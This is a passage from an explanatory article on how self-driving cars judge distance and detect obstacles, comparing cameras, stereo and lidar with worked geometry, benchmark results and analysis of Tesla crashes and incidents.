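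Other researchers have collected pictures that do deceive. *The 3D Mirage* (2025) assembled 468 photographs of street art, murals and large advertisements that look three-dimensional. About 80 per cent of the scenes are outdoors and 40 per cent are on pedestrian walkways, where a painted hole or step might make a car brake unnecessarily. *Stereo Anywhere* (2024) includes 26 staged scenes with flat patterns that look like holes in walls or floors and easily fool single-picture networks. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) gathered almost 3,000 scenes and found that such illusions fooled leading networks of every kind tested, including those that compare two or more views. Adding cameras therefore does not fully solve the problem by itself, because networks that compare views also rely on learned expectations.

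A solid surface that looks like open road is an especially dangerous illusion for a driver. In March 2025 the American video maker Mark Rober drove a Tesla on Autopilot through a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it, while a car with lidar stopped in front of the wall. When another driver soon repeated the test, an older Tesla failed, but one with newer hardware and software stopped. Painted walls across roads are extremely rare, so the test reveals little about accident rates. It is more useful for understanding what information a single picture contains. From the right spot, a picture of a perfectly painted wall is identical to a picture of the road, so no network can tell them apart from one picture.

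Video can reveal that a scene is painted on a wall, because everything in the painting grows at a rate set by the wall's distance. Suppose a car drives at 20 metres per second towards a wall 50 metres ahead, on which someone has painted a parked car that appears to be 100 metres away. The painted car and a real one 100 metres away would both be 36 pixels wide at first. The moving car needs 43 metres to stop, so its software has about a third of a second to detect the wall before the car must brake. By then the painted car would be 41.5 pixels wide and the real one 38.6, a difference of about 3 pixels, which a good camera can easily record.

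## Judging distance from several views: stereo and motion

A second picture from a different position can supply the scale that a single picture lacks. It can come from another camera on the same car, an arrangement called stereo, or from the same camera a moment later, after the car has moved.

### The geometry of two cameras

Take two identical cameras that point the same way, with the right-hand one B metres to the right of the other. This distance is the baseline. A point X metres to the side of the left camera's axis is X − B metres to the side of the right camera's, and it is Z metres ahead of both. The pinhole formula puts it at fX/Z in the left picture and f(X − B)/Z in the right one. The gap between these two positions, in pixels, is the disparity:

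d = fB/Z, and therefore Z = fB/d

The carmaker knows the focal length f and the distance B between the cameras, so a measured disparity gives a distance in metres. A half-size model car at half the distance looks the same as a real car to one camera, but has twice the disparity. The software doesn't need to recognise an object to measure its distance. Huang (2026), in *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving*, considers this critical for safety, because fallen cargo or an unusual vehicle may resemble nothing in a network's training data.

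Stereo gets worse quickly with distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and a baseline of 0.3 metres, the disparity is 60 pixels at 10 metres, 30 at 20 metres, 6 at 100 metres and 3 at 200 metres. Between 10 and 20 metres, one pixel of disparity covers a third of a metre. Between 100 and 200 metres it covers 33 metres. An error of Δd in the disparity therefore shifts the distance by about

ΔZ ≈ Z²Δd/(fB)

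The table gives the result for an error of a quarter of a pixel.

| Distance | Baseline 0.1 m | Baseline 0.3 m | Baseline 1.2 m | Lidar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 3.1 m | 1.0 m | 0.3 m | under 0.05 m |
| 100 m | 12.5 m | 4.2 m | 1.0 m | under 0.05 m |
| 200 m | 50 m | 17 m | 4.2 m | under 0.05 m |

A matching error of a quarter of a pixel is a cautious assumption for a clear view of a vehicle. *StereoNet* (2018) reports that older matching methods reach about a tenth of a pixel at best in realistic conditions, while its own neural network reached 0.03. *Stereoscopic Methods for High-Performance Object Detection and Distance Estimation* (Pinggera, 2018) measured the accuracy achievable on the road, using objects 50 to 160 metres away and a long-range radar as the reference. The best methods combined many estimates from the same object and kept the scatter of the error below a tenth of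 a pixel. With an error of a tenth of a pixel, the pair with a 0.3-metre baseline is off by about 1.7 metres at 100 metres.

### Lidar's few centimetres

A lidar measures distance by timing an echo, so its error stays roughly constant with distance as long as the echo is strong. A timing error of a third of a billionth of a second shifts the measured distance by 5 centimetres, whether the object is 20 or 200 metres away. *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF) Design for Vehicle Position Tracking* reports an error below 5 centimetres for raw lidar points and uses them as the reference for judging other measurements. At 100 metres, that makes lidar more than 80 times as accurate as the stereo pair with the 0.3-metre baseline and about 20 times as accurate as the one with the 1.2-metre baseline.

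Braking requires much less precision than this, since even a 10 per cent error in distance lowers a car's safe speed by only about 5 kilometres per hour. Measuring closing speed requires more, because a stereo system calculates it from the change in distance. Pinggera's best methods kept the variation of the disparity error over time below a twentieth of a pixel. A change of that size over half a second would still cause an error of 1.7 metres per second in the 0.3-metre pair's estimate of the closing speed of a car 100 metres away. A 5-centimetre error in a lidar's distance measurement would cause an error of only 0.1 metres per second over the same interval.

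Lidar takes far fewer measurements than a camera, though. Hesai's AT128, a lidar in series-production cars, has beams 0.1 degrees apart horizontally and 0.2 degrees apart vertically. At 100 metres the gaps are about 17 and 35 centimetres, so roughly 45 beams hit the back of a car that covers more than 1,000 pixels in the example camera. At 200 metres only about 11 beams hit it. Turning those points into objects also adds error. *Extended Kalman Filter (EKF) Design for Vehicle Position Tracking* found that averaging the lidar points in the area of a detected vehicle gave a much less accurate distance than the raw points.

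A tyre lying flat in the lane, 0.6 metres wide and 0.2 metres high, is hard for both lidar and cameras to detect. At 100 metres it fits between two rows of the lidar's beams, so a single scan can miss it. It covers about 50 pixels in the camera image, but the software has to determine that it sticks up from the road. The road visible just above the tyre's top edge is 117 metres away, and its disparity differs from the tyre's by 0.9 pixels with the 0.3-metre baseline and by 3.4 pixels with the 1.2-metre baseline. Pinggera's detector uses this difference. For each small patch of the image, it tests whether a flat road or an upright surface fits the two views better, without relying on a list of object types. It detected small obstacles and distant vehicles from further away than other general-purpose methods, with fewer false alarms.

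### When the two pictures don't match

To measure disparity, the software takes a small patch of the left picture, slides it along the same row of the right picture and keeps the position where the two look most alike. It then refines that position to a fraction of a pixel, based on how quickly the match worsens on either side. Huang's method compares each pixel with its 24 neighbours and records only which of them are brighter, so a difference in exposure between the cameras has little effect on the match.

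The search fails where patches look alike. *Object Disparity* (2021) calls a single pixel a very weak matching target and lists bare surfaces, repeated textures and hidden areas among the places where matching is unreliable. On a blank wall, every position along the row fits equally well. A long horizontal edge doesn't help, because patches along it also look alike. The white trailers in the two Florida crashes would therefore have been poor targets for stereo too, except at their wheels, corners and lettering.

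Repeated patterns are worse because they produce wrong distances with high confidence. Suppose a fence 30 metres away has bars every 15 centimetres. The bars are 10 pixels apart in the picture, and with a 0.3-metre baseline the true disparity is 20 pixels. If the software matches a bar with its neighbour, it measures a disparity of 10 or 30 pixels and places the fence 60 or 20 metres away.

A reflection can match perfectly between the two pictures and still give the wrong position. A street lamp mirrored in a wet road appears in both, and its calculated position is as far below the road as the real lamp is above it. At night, photon noise makes the two patches differ even when they show the same thing. Near the edge of a close object, one camera also sees a strip of background that is hidden from the other, so that strip has no match.

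Software can catch many of these errors. Huang's software searches for a match from the left picture to the right and then back again, and accepts the match only if it returns close to where it started. It also rejects a stereo distance that differs too much from the single-picture estimate. But a rejected match leaves that spot without a stereo distance, so the system has to fall back on the single-picture clues that stereo was meant to replace.

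### A hundredth of a degree

The stereo formula assumes that both cameras point in exactly the same direction. If one of them turns towards or away from the other by θ radians, every disparity changes by fθ pixels, and the distance error is about

ΔZ ≈ θZ²/B

A turn of 0.01 degrees shifts the disparity by 0.35 pixels. At 100 metres this adds an error of 5.8 metres with the 0.3-metre baseline and 1.5 metres with the 1.2-metre one. A camera module 2 centimetres wide turns that far if one edge moves by 3.5 thousandths of a millimetre. Huang attributes such drift to vibration, heat and gradual settling. Calibration can matter more than the choice of matching method. *See far with TPNET* (2018) cites a comparison by Pinggera and colleagues in which the algorithms differed by less than a thirtieth of a pixel, while a deviation in calibration reduced accuracy by up to a tenth of a pixel.

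Vertical misalignment is easy to notice because matching points lie on different rows. Huang's software tries several vertical offsets and keeps the one that yields the most matches. An inward or outward turn is harder to notice because the pictures still match well, even though everything appears at the wrong distance. Huang corrects this by comparing stereo distances with radar distances over many objects, so this stereo system depends on a radar for its accuracy. A camera-only system would need another reference, such as hills on the horizon, which should have almost no disparity, or stationary objects, which should approach at the car's speed.

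### How far apart the cameras sit

Tesla's forward cameras share a small housing at the top of the windscreen and are probably no more than about 10 centimetres apart. At that spacing, a quarter-pixel error puts the distance estimate off by 12.5 metres at 100 metres. The cameras also have different focal lengths, as Miller describes, so the software can match their images only as finely as the wider view allows. If the wider camera covers 120 degrees, its focal length is about 800 pixels and the error rises to 31 metres. Tesla's side cameras are further from the others, but their views overlap mostly to the sides of the car. Stereo can help a Tesla in a car park or at a junction, but it adds little on a motorway.

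Subaru's EyeSight, the two-camera system that did well in the IIHS dummy tests, has matched cameras on either side of the rear-view mirror, roughly 35 centimetres apart. With the example's focal length, that spacing would give a distance error of about 3.6 metres at 100 metres. The lorry that Ghilotti and colleagues used for their recordings has cameras about 1.57 metres apart, which a car could match only by putting its cameras near the edges of its roof or windscreen.

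Cameras mounted far apart are harder to keep aligned because the car's body flexes. A wide baseline also gives nearby objects very large disparities. The network in *FoundationStereo* (2025) searches disparities up to 416 pixels by default, so with a 1.2-metre baseline and the example's focal length it could not match anything closer than 5.8 metres. The cameras must also take their pictures at the same instant. If one fires 5 milliseconds late, a car crossing at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 centimetres between the two pictures. That is a quarter of a 0.3-metre baseline, and it makes the measured distance 20 to 33 per cent wrong.

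The comparison with human drivers supports Tesla's case for relying on cameras. People's eyes are about 6.5 centimetres apart, so stereo is a weak clue to distance for them too at 100 metres, and many countries let people with sight in one eye drive. A car can evidently drive at a human level without good long-range stereo if its other clues are as good as a person's.

### Distance from the car's own movement

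A moving camera provides its own second view. Suppose a stationary point lies X metres to the side and Z metres ahead, and the car drives T metres straight towards it. The point moves outward in the picture, from fX/Z to fX/(Z − T), a shift of

fXT/(Z(Z − T))

The car knows T from its wheel speed, so it can calculate the distance from the shift, a method called motion parallax. This works very well for objects at a large angle from its direction of travel, because the car soon covers a distance far longer than the widest possible gap between two cameras mounted on it.

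Estimating distance from the car's own motion works worst straight ahead, because a point exactly in the direction of travel doesn't shift in the image at all. A point 1 metre to the side and 100 metres ahead shifts by only 0.6 pixels while the car advances 3 metres, which takes a tenth of a second at motorway speed. For that point, the 3 metres of travel give no more depth information than two cameras 3 centimetres apart. A quarter-pixel error in measuring the shift could place the point anywhere between 69 and 163 metres away, when its true distance is 97 metres.

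The estimate improves if the software waits a full second. In that time the car covers 30 metres, the shift grows to 8.6 pixels, and the same error changes the estimated distance by only about 2 metres. But the car is then 70 metres from the point and needs 90 metres to stop from that speed. The software therefore has to react to weak evidence or use other clues during the first second.

An obstacle in the lane has width, so its picture grows as the car approaches, even if its centre stays still. The rate of growth gives the time to collision, and if the obstacle is stationary, multiplying that time by the car's speed gives the distance. Miller argues that lidar would detect a car stopped just behind a hill crest at once, while a camera system would need longer to estimate its distance. The delay is small at close range. If the stopped car is 50 metres away and the Tesla is travelling at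 24 metres per second, the stopped car's picture grows from 72 to 75.6 pixels in a tenth of a second, enough to estimate the distance to within about 7 per cent. A lidar that scans 10 times a second can take as long to complete one scan. At 100 metres, the picture grows by less than one pixel in a tenth of a second, and the error is close to 30 per cent.

The car's rotation disturbs the measurement. A pitch of 0.1 degrees moves the whole picture by 3.5 pixels, almost six times the shift in the first example. Schwarzkopf and colleagues found that estimating position 10 times a second was too slow to capture their car's quick pitching and rolling, so they corrected their lidar and radar data with a motion sensor that took 50 readings a second. A camera system can also measure rotation from the picture itself, because the shift from rotation doesn't depend on a point's distance.

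### Other things that move

Estimating distance from motion parallax assumes that the scene is stationary. If an object moves, the software may mistake its movement for parallax. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car doing 20. The gap closes at 10 metres per second, but software that assumed the car ahead was stationary would place it 150 metres away, three times its true distance. An oncoming car at 30 metres per second would appear at half its true distance.

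People crossing the road can be just as misleading. Suppose a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead and 2 metres to the side, walking towards the car's path at 1.2 metres per second, while the car drives at 30 metres per second. They will meet in 1.7 seconds. Until then the pedestrian stays at the same place in the picture, because the inward walk exactly cancels the outward parallax. Sailors use the same principle when they treat a ship on a constant bearing as being on a collision course. A system using parallax alone would judge this pedestrian to be distant and harmless, and only the growth of the pedestrian's image would reveal the danger.

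When the car drives straight, stationary points move through the image along lines that spread out from the direction of travel, so anything that moves off those lines must itself be moving. But a car in the same lane moves along those lines, and a pedestrian on a collision course stays at the same point in the image. For these, the software needs stereo, which takes both pictures at the same instant, or the road-contact and size clues from a single picture.

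### How video networks combine the clues

The simplest way to combine clues is to weight each one by its reliability. At 100 metres, road contact and size together gave an error of a little under 8 metres. Adding stereo with a 0.1-metre baseline, which has an error of 12.5 metres, would reduce this to about 6.7 metres if the errors were independent. Motion would reduce it further within a second, but only for stationary objects.

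A network learns such weights from examples instead of following a rule. In a keynote at a computer-vision workshop, Elluswamy (2023) described how Tesla's network did this at the time. A first stage extracted visual features from the video of eight cameras. A transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, then combined these features across cameras and over time, with "some geometry thrown in". The network then predicted which parts of the space around the car were occupied and how they were moving. Such a network can use parallax where it is strong and learned knowledge of roads and cars where parallax is weak, but it still gives an answer when both are poor.

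Tesla can train on more accurate geometry than its cars can measure while driving. Elluswamy showed scenes that the company reconstructs offline from several Teslas that passed the same place on different trips. Two cars in neighbouring lanes, 3.6 metres apart, act like a stereo pair, and a quarter-pixel error then changes the estimated distance to something 100 metres away by only 0.35 metres. The reconstruction also estimates all the cameras' positions and directions together. It provides labels for lanes, kerbs and barriers without lidar, but parked cars and other things may have moved between trips. Elluswamy said that moving vehicles are easy to handle because the software already treats them as movable, but that arbitrary objects such as flying bins need other signals in the data.

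The same talk included a network that predicts future video for all eight cameras. Its predictions kept objects consistent between cameras even though nobody had built in rules about three dimensions. This suggests that a network can learn parallax from video alone. But a consistent picture can still have the wrong scale, and the talk did not include measurements of distance error in metres.

### Tests against long-range lidar

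The two long-range tests of single-picture networks also covered networks with several views, though neither included Tesla's. Ghilotti and colleagues, who trained the networks on their highway recordings, measured these average errors in metres:

| Network | Cameras | 0–50 m | 50–150 m | 150–250 m | Over 250 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeDepth | Stereo pair | 2.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 69 |
| NMRF | Stereo pair | 3.4 | 9.1 | 21 | 41 |
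| UniDepthV2 | One | 2.7 | 10.6 | 28 | 103 |
| MapAnything | Five, overlapping | 5.1 | 16.7 | 39 | 121 |
| R3D3 | Five, overlapping | 8.0 | 25 | 74 | 181 |

Between 50 and 250 metres, the best stereo network had errors 20 to 30 per cent smaller than the best single-picture network, a modest gain for cameras 1.57 metres apart. Their focal length is at least about 3,900 pixels, so a quarter-pixel matching error should shift the distance by about 0.4 metres at 100 metres, or 1.2 metres if the network works on pictures shrunk threefold. Gross mismatches probably explain most of the difference between these figures and the measured errors. BridgeDepth failed on 29 per cent of pixels, which by the usual definition means the disparity was wrong by more than 3 pixels and 5 per cent. The team kept its sensors aligned to within 0.015 degrees, but a misalignment of that size could still add 6.7 metres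 of error at 200 metres. They also used depth networks to make the lidar reference more consistent over time, so some of the disagreement may come from the reference.

The networks that used five overlapping cameras did worse than a good network with one camera. R3D3, a 2023 design, compares neighbouring cameras and successive frames and refines the result with learned single-picture depth, yet it had the largest errors at every distance. The networks differ in too many ways for this to show that the extra views made the estimates worse, but overlapping cameras and video don't guarantee accurate distances on a highway.

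In the German test, Schwarzkopf and colleagues used stereo networks without retraining them. *FoundationStereo* did best at every range, although its training data were mostly computer-generated scenes:

| | 0–100 m | 100–200 m | Over 200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average disparity error | 2.2 pixels | 1.6 pixels | 1.2 pixels |
| Pixels wrong by more than one pixel | 38% | 21% | 17% |
| Relative distance error | 13% | 17% | 18% |
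| Pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance | 96% | 83% | 76% |

The disparity error shrinks with distance while the distance error grows, as expected from the formula. Misalignment may cause some of the remaining error. The team calibrated its sensors to within 0.1 degrees, and turning one camera relative to the other by a third of that would shift every disparity by about one pixel.

A stereo matching algorithm from 2008 that uses no learning estimated distance to within a factor of 1.25 for 58 per cent of the pixels beyond 200 metres. The best single-picture network did so for 1.2 per cent. The stereo pair and the single camera had different resolutions and views, so the comparison is not exact, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. At long range, a second viewpoint helped more than what these networks had learned about how roads look. Stereo can therefore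 improve distance estimates in a camera-only car without lidar, but Tesla's cameras are poorly suited to it because they are close together.

The tests provide little evidence about bad weather, where stereo may have an advantage. Huang cites a comparison in which lidar returned valid data for 40 per cent of its measurements in heavy rain and 20 per cent in fog, while stereo returned valid data for 70 per cent in both. The figures come from NODAR, a company that sells stereo systems, and valid measurements are not necessarily accurate.

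## Finding obstacles in three dimensions

A self-driving car needs a map of the obstacles around it, which takes more than a distance for every pixel. The software has to work out which pixels in eight videos show the same object, where that object is, how big it is and where it is going. Neural networks now do this in one pass. Researchers have compared camera, lidar and combined versions on public recordings, and the results show fairly clearly which objects cameras miss and which they detect but put in the wrong place.

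### From several videos to one map

The network first reduces each picture to a coarse grid of features, which are lists of numbers describing small patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture 2,800 pixels wide becomes a grid 175 patches wide. Training determines what the numbers stand for. Some may indicate wheels, and others wet road.

The network then has to place the features in three-dimensional space. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (Philion and Fidler, 2020) does this by spreading each feature along its line of sight. Suppose a patch shows part of a van, and the network gives a 70 per cent chance that the van is 50 metres away and a 30 per cent chance that it is 55. It copies the patch's features onto a flat grid of the ground seen from above, called a bird's-eye view, with a weight of 0.7 at 50 metres and 0.3 at 55. All the cameras write to the same grid, so a lorry that spans two pictures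 becomes one object.

BEVFormer, a network from 2022, works in the opposite direction. It starts from a cell of the grid, calculates where that cell would appear in each picture and collects the features there using attention, an operation that weights each input by its learned relevance. All the cells along one line of sight collect the same features, so a single van can show up at several distances. Finding the correct distance requires the clues from the last two sections, such as road contact, size and parallax.

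To help with that, the network keeps its previous map, shifts it by the distance the car has travelled and merges it with the new one. At 30 metres per second and 10 maps a second, each shift is 3 metres. Merging the maps can keep a pedestrian on the map just after they walk behind a van. The shift puts anything that moved on its own in the wrong cell, so the network has to learn to match it with its new position.

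The last stage turns the map into output a driving program can use, which in most published networks is a set of boxes, each with a position, size, heading, speed, object type and confidence.

### Obstacles without names

A box detector finds the types of object on its training list. If the list contains only cars, lorries and pedestrians, training treats mattresses, overturned trailers and fallen ladders as background, and the network learns to ignore them. Adding types to the list helps only with objects that someone anticipated.

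Tesla addressed this problem with the occupancy network, which Elluswamy described in his 2023 keynote. It divides the space around the car into small blocks called voxels, estimates the probability that each one contains something, and predicts how the contents are moving. It can detect an object without classifying it, so it handles a mattress the same way as a car. It can also represent shapes that a box describes badly, such as a lorry with a ladder sticking out. Tesla ran the network in real time in customers' cars and also used it in its humanoid robot, which is consistent with the claim that it does not depend on a list of road users.

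The size of the voxels limits the detail the map can show. Elluswamy said choosing the size was a trade-off with memory and computing, and that the car and the robot could use different sizes. A common research version uses 640,000 voxels, each 0.4 metres wide, to cover 40 metres in each direction. Showing the shape of a tyre lying flat takes voxels of about 0.1 metres, and the network would need some 256 million of those to reach 100 metres. Elluswamy mentioned a way to avoid this, in which the software queries the network about particular points instead of filling in the whole grid.

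Occupancy also leaves out what an object is made of. Elluswamy's examples were flying paper and smoke, which occupy space although a car can drive through them. A system that brakes for every occupied voxel will brake for a plastic bag. He presented this as a reason to train networks that predict future video, which can in principle learn how paper behaves. With its current end-to-end design, the car no longer needs an explicit map to drive. But the network still has to respond to unfamiliar objects in the lane, and having it predict which space is occupied remains the clearest way to train and check that ability.

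### How the benchmarks keep score

The most widely used test is nuScenes, a set of 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. The cars carried six cameras, a lidar and five radars. Detectors must find ten types of object, from buses to traffic cones.

The main measure is mean average precision, or mAP. To calculate it, the test program sorts a detector's reports by confidence and goes down the list. At each point it computes precision, the share of reports so far that match a real object, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. Average precision is roughly the area under the curve of precision against recall. A detector that finds every object with no false alarms scores 100 per cent.

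A report counts as a match if its centre lies close enough to the real object's centre on the ground. nuScenes uses four limits, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and averages the results over the limits and over the ten types. It then combines mAP with five kinds of error in the matched objects:

nuScenes score = (5 × mAP + the sum of (1 − error) over five errors)/10

The five errors are in position, size, heading, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. The program caps each at 1. It measures position error in metres, and only for objects matched within 2 metres.

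| Network | Sensors | Year | mAP | Position error | nuScenes score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | Lidar | 2021 | 60.3% | 0.26 m | 67.3% |
| BEVFormer | Cameras | 2022 | 48.1% | 0.58 m | 56.9% |
| BEVFusion | Cameras and lidar | 2022 | 70.2% | 0.26 m | 72.9% |
| StreamPETR | Cameras | 2023 | 62.0% | 0.47 m | 67.6% |
| Sparse4D v3, offline | Cameras, including later frames | 2023 | 66.8% | 0.35 m | 71.9% |

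Camera networks improved very quickly. In 2023 StreamPETR slightly outscored CenterPoint, which had been a leading lidar detector two years earlier. The offline version of Sparse4D scored higher still, but it used future frames, which a moving car does not have. Lidar and fused detectors improved too. In 2024 the lidar network LION reached an mAP of 69.8 per cent, and IS-Fusion, which uses cameras and lidar, reached 73.0. Cameras had closed a large gap with earlier lidar detectors, but the best detectors combining both sensors still outscored those using either one alone.

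The lidar and cameras used in the nuScenes test are both dated. The lidar has 32 beams, with rows about 1.2 metres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so a person there may reflect only one or two rows. Current car lidars are several times finer. The nuScenes cameras have 1.4 megapixels, compared with five in Tesla's. The test counts cars only up to 50 metres away, pedestrians up to 40 and traffic cones up to 30. A car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 90 metres to stop, so nuScenes tests detection only at distances suited to town driving.

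### Missed or misplaced

An mAP score combines missed objects and misplaced ones, though the two errors matter very differently to a driver. A detector that finds every car but places each one 1.5 metres too far away passes the limits of 2 and 4 metres, fails the other two and scores 50 per cent. A detector that misses half the cars but places the rest perfectly scores nearly the same, yet it would be lethal, while the first is a decent basis for driving.

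Cameras are more prone to the first kind of failure. For the example camera, with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a one-pixel error in direction misplaces an object 90 metres away by less than 5 centimetres sideways. A 5 per cent error in distance, about the average for the best depth networks on the KITTI recordings, misplaces it by 4.5 metres. The next table shows how a detector with exactly that distance error would perform. The last column uses the stricter rule of the Waymo Open Dataset, which requires a vehicle's predicted and real boxes to overlap by 70 per cent. For a car 4.5 metres long, seen from behind, that allows a distance error of only 0.8 metres.

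| Distance to car | Error in distance | nuScenes limits met | Waymo's 70% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 0.75 m | 1, 2 and 4 m | Yes |
| 30 m | 1.5 m | 2 and 4 m | No |
| 50 m | 2.5 m | 4 m | No |
| 90 m | 4.5 m | None | No |

By 50 metres this detector fails most of the tests even though it has missed nothing. A lidar detector, with an error of a few centimetres, passes them all if its network estimates the car's length well. The length has to be estimated because the laser hits only the side of the car facing the sensor. The overlap rule allows less error for small objects. Waymo requires 50 per cent overlap for pedestrians, so a box 0.8 metres deep can be off by about 27 centimetres, or about half of one per cent of the distance at 50 metres.

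In 2022, Waymo researchers tested how much of the camera's deficit comes from errors in estimating distance. They proposed a score, LET-3D-AP, that allows errors along the line of sight up to a chosen share of the distance but still penalises errors to the side. With a tolerance of 10 per cent, good camera detectors outperformed popular lidar detectors, though these were not necessarily the best lidar detectors. This is strong support for Tesla's position, from a group with no reason to favour it. It means that the cameras on Waymo's cars had recorded most of the objects, and the networks had found them in roughly the right direction.

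Forgiving a 10 per cent error in distance is reasonable for braking in a straight line, where it makes a difference of a few kilometres per hour. On a bend, the error also shifts an object sideways relative to the lanes. A road with a curve radius of 500 metres bends 8.1 metres to the side over 90 metres and 9.8 metres over 99. If the software places a car that is 90 metres ahead 10 per cent too far along the line of sight, the car appears 99 metres ahead and 8.9 metres to the side. This puts it about 0.9 metres from its true position in the lane, or a quarter of a lane's width.

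At longer distances lidar loses part of its lead because its points become sparser. Argoverse 2, another public dataset, is used to test detectors on 26 types of object up to 150 metres away. Far3D, a camera network from 2023, outscored several lidar detectors on it. But all of them had an mAP of only about 30 per cent, so neither sensor was dependable over that range. The lidars in the dataset were also coarse by current standards.

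### Four pixels of debris

Objects lying on the road test detection itself. By the pinhole formula, a piece of debris 0.2 metres high, 90 metres ahead, is

2,000 × 0.2/90 ≈ 4.4 pixels

high. If it is 0.6 metres wide it covers about 13 pixels across and some 59 in all. The table compares this with larger objects at the same distance. The lidar column uses the beam spacing of Hesai's AT128.

| Object 90 m ahead | Width × height | Camera pixels | Lidar returns per scan |
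|---|---|---|---|
| Debris | 0.6 × 0.2 m | 59 | 2 or 3 on average |
| Child | 0.35 × 1.1 m | 190 | 8 |
| Adult | 0.5 × 1.7 m | 420 | 17 |
| Back of a car | 1.8 × 1.5 m | 1,330 | 55 |

The lidar detects the debris less reliably than the average suggests. Its rows are 31 centimetres apart at that distance, so a row hits the object in about 64 per cent of scans and yields about four returns. The other scans contain no returns from the object. The rows move along the road with the car, so a miss lasts only two or three scans, or about a quarter of a second. Four returns from 10 or 20 centimetres above the road are limited but direct evidence of something solid. A lidar with rows 0.05 degrees apart would put two or three rows on the same object.

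The camera records about 24 pixels for every lidar return, but identifying debris is still harder with the camera, because a dark patch 4 pixels high can be a tyre, a repair in the tarmac or a shadow. The software may also lose detail by shrinking the picture to save computing. If it shrinks the picture threefold, as Ghilotti and colleagues had to with their lorry recordings, the debris is about 1.5 pixels high. At 45 metres the debris covers four times as many pixels, but by then the car can no longer stop in time.

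Something like this happened in September 2025, when two Tesla enthusiasts tried to cross the United States in a Model Y using Full Self-Driving. Electrek reported that the car drove over a piece of metal debris within the first 60 miles and damaged its suspension. In their video, the passenger notices the debris well in advance, in daylight, but the driver takes the wheel too late. Enough light reached the windscreen for a person to see the debris, but it is not known whether it was also clear in the camera's picture. One incident also can't show how often such things happen.

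Musk has acknowledged a related problem in town. At the start of October 2026, Tesla moved the closing time of its Austin taxis from 10 to 11 p.m., and he said the main obstacle to running later was pets that are hard to see, "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". In *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, Lambert (2026) called this a textbook weakness of cameras and exactly what lidar and radar handle.

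The numbers partly support Lambert. A taxi at 40 kilometres per hour needs 16 metres to stop. At that distance a kitten 0.3 metres long and 0.15 metres high covers about 700 pixels and the headlights light it well, so the main problem is contrast rather than sharpness or photon noise. If the kitten's fur differs from the road by 5 per cent, cracks and stains in the tarmac differ by more. A lidar would get nearly 30 returns from the kitten, well above the road surface, and their height would not depend on its colour. Radar would help less than Lambert suggests, since a small animal reflects little and an ordinary car radar measures shape poorly. Lidar does not prevent every such death either. In October 2025 a lidar-equipped Waymo taxi in San Francisco killed a well-known shop cat that had gone under the car as it was pulling away.

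### Two trailers in Florida

Critics of cameras often cite the two fatal trailer crashes in Florida. The investigators' reports support a more complicated explanation of these crashes than Miller's account of a white trailer against a bright sky.

The first crash happened near Williston on the afternoon of 7 May 2016. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a lorry turned left across the path of a Model S travelling at 74 miles per hour in a 65 zone. The car hit the right side of the trailer and passed underneath, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver. Neither the collision warning nor the automatic braking activated, as NHTSA also found. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that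 Autopilot's design had allowed this inattention.

Tesla said that Autopilot, which used radar and ultrasonic sensors as well as a camera, had not detected the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. Federal regulators calculated that the trailer should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds. The car covered about 230 metres in that time, more than twice the 108 metres it needed to stop.

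The second crash, at Delray Beach on 1 March 2019, cannot have had the same cause, because it happened before dawn on an unlit road. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* (2020) gives the time as 6:17 a.m., four minutes before civil twilight began and 27 minutes before sunrise. The Model 3 was doing 69 miles per hour in a 55 zone with its headlights dipped. The driver had switched on Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car detected no force on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. A lorry slowed at a stop sign without stopping and crossed at about 11 miles per hour. Its trailer had reflective tape along the lower edge, 3.6 feet (1.1 metres) above the road. Again the car neither warned the driver nor braked.

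Both cars carried a forward radar. After the first crash, Musk said that Tesla had changed the system to give radar a larger part in detecting objects, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB*. The investigators confirm that the cruise control in the 2019 car used the camera and radar together to look for vehicles ahead, and still held the car's speed until the impact. Because both crashes involved an early system that combined camera and radar, they cannot show what happens when a car relies on cameras alone.

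The radar probably failed because it couldn't distinguish the trailer from a road sign or a bridge. A trailer crossing at a right angle has almost no speed towards the car, so the radar sees it approach at about the car's own speed, as it would a stationary object. Radars of that period could hardly measure height, and designers commonly had the software ignore such echoes to prevent needless braking. A lidar would have measured a wall starting more than a metre above the road, with nothing beneath it. An occupancy network addresses the same weakness with cameras, since it would mark the voxels at windscreen height as full whatever the object was.

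Good sensing might not have been enough at Delray Beach. By a rough calculation from the lorry's length and speed, its front crossed the car's path about 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was some 80 metres away and needed 95 to stop. Braking at that moment would have cut the car's speed from 31 metres per second to around 13 by the time it hit the lorry. To avoid the crash altogether, the software had to recognise that the lorry was not stopping at its stop sign and infer that it would pull out. Elluswamy made this point about crossing traffic in general in 2023, when he said Tesla had recently become the first company, to the best of his knowledge, to ship automatic braking for it. The car has to judge whether the other vehicle will stop, which depends on stop lines, traffic lights and the room that vehicle has, and a better distance sensor does not supply that judgement.

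### Lidar as a teacher

Even a car without lidar may get much of its ability from lidar data used in training. Annotators drew the boxes in nuScenes and the Waymo dataset around objects in lidar point clouds, so every camera network in the table above was trained on positions measured by lidar. Researchers make labels for occupancy networks in a similar way, by combining many lidar scans of the same street.

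BEVDepth, a camera network from 2022, showed how much accurate distances improve detection. It started from a detector of the Lift, Splat, Shoot kind, which had learned distances only indirectly, from whether its boxes came out right, and had an mAP of about 28 per cent on nuScenes. Giving the same design lidar distances in place of its own estimates raised the mAP to 47 per cent. BEVDepth then used lidar points as training targets for its distance estimates, so the car needed only cameras after training. It was the first camera network to pass 60 per cent on the nuScenes detection score.

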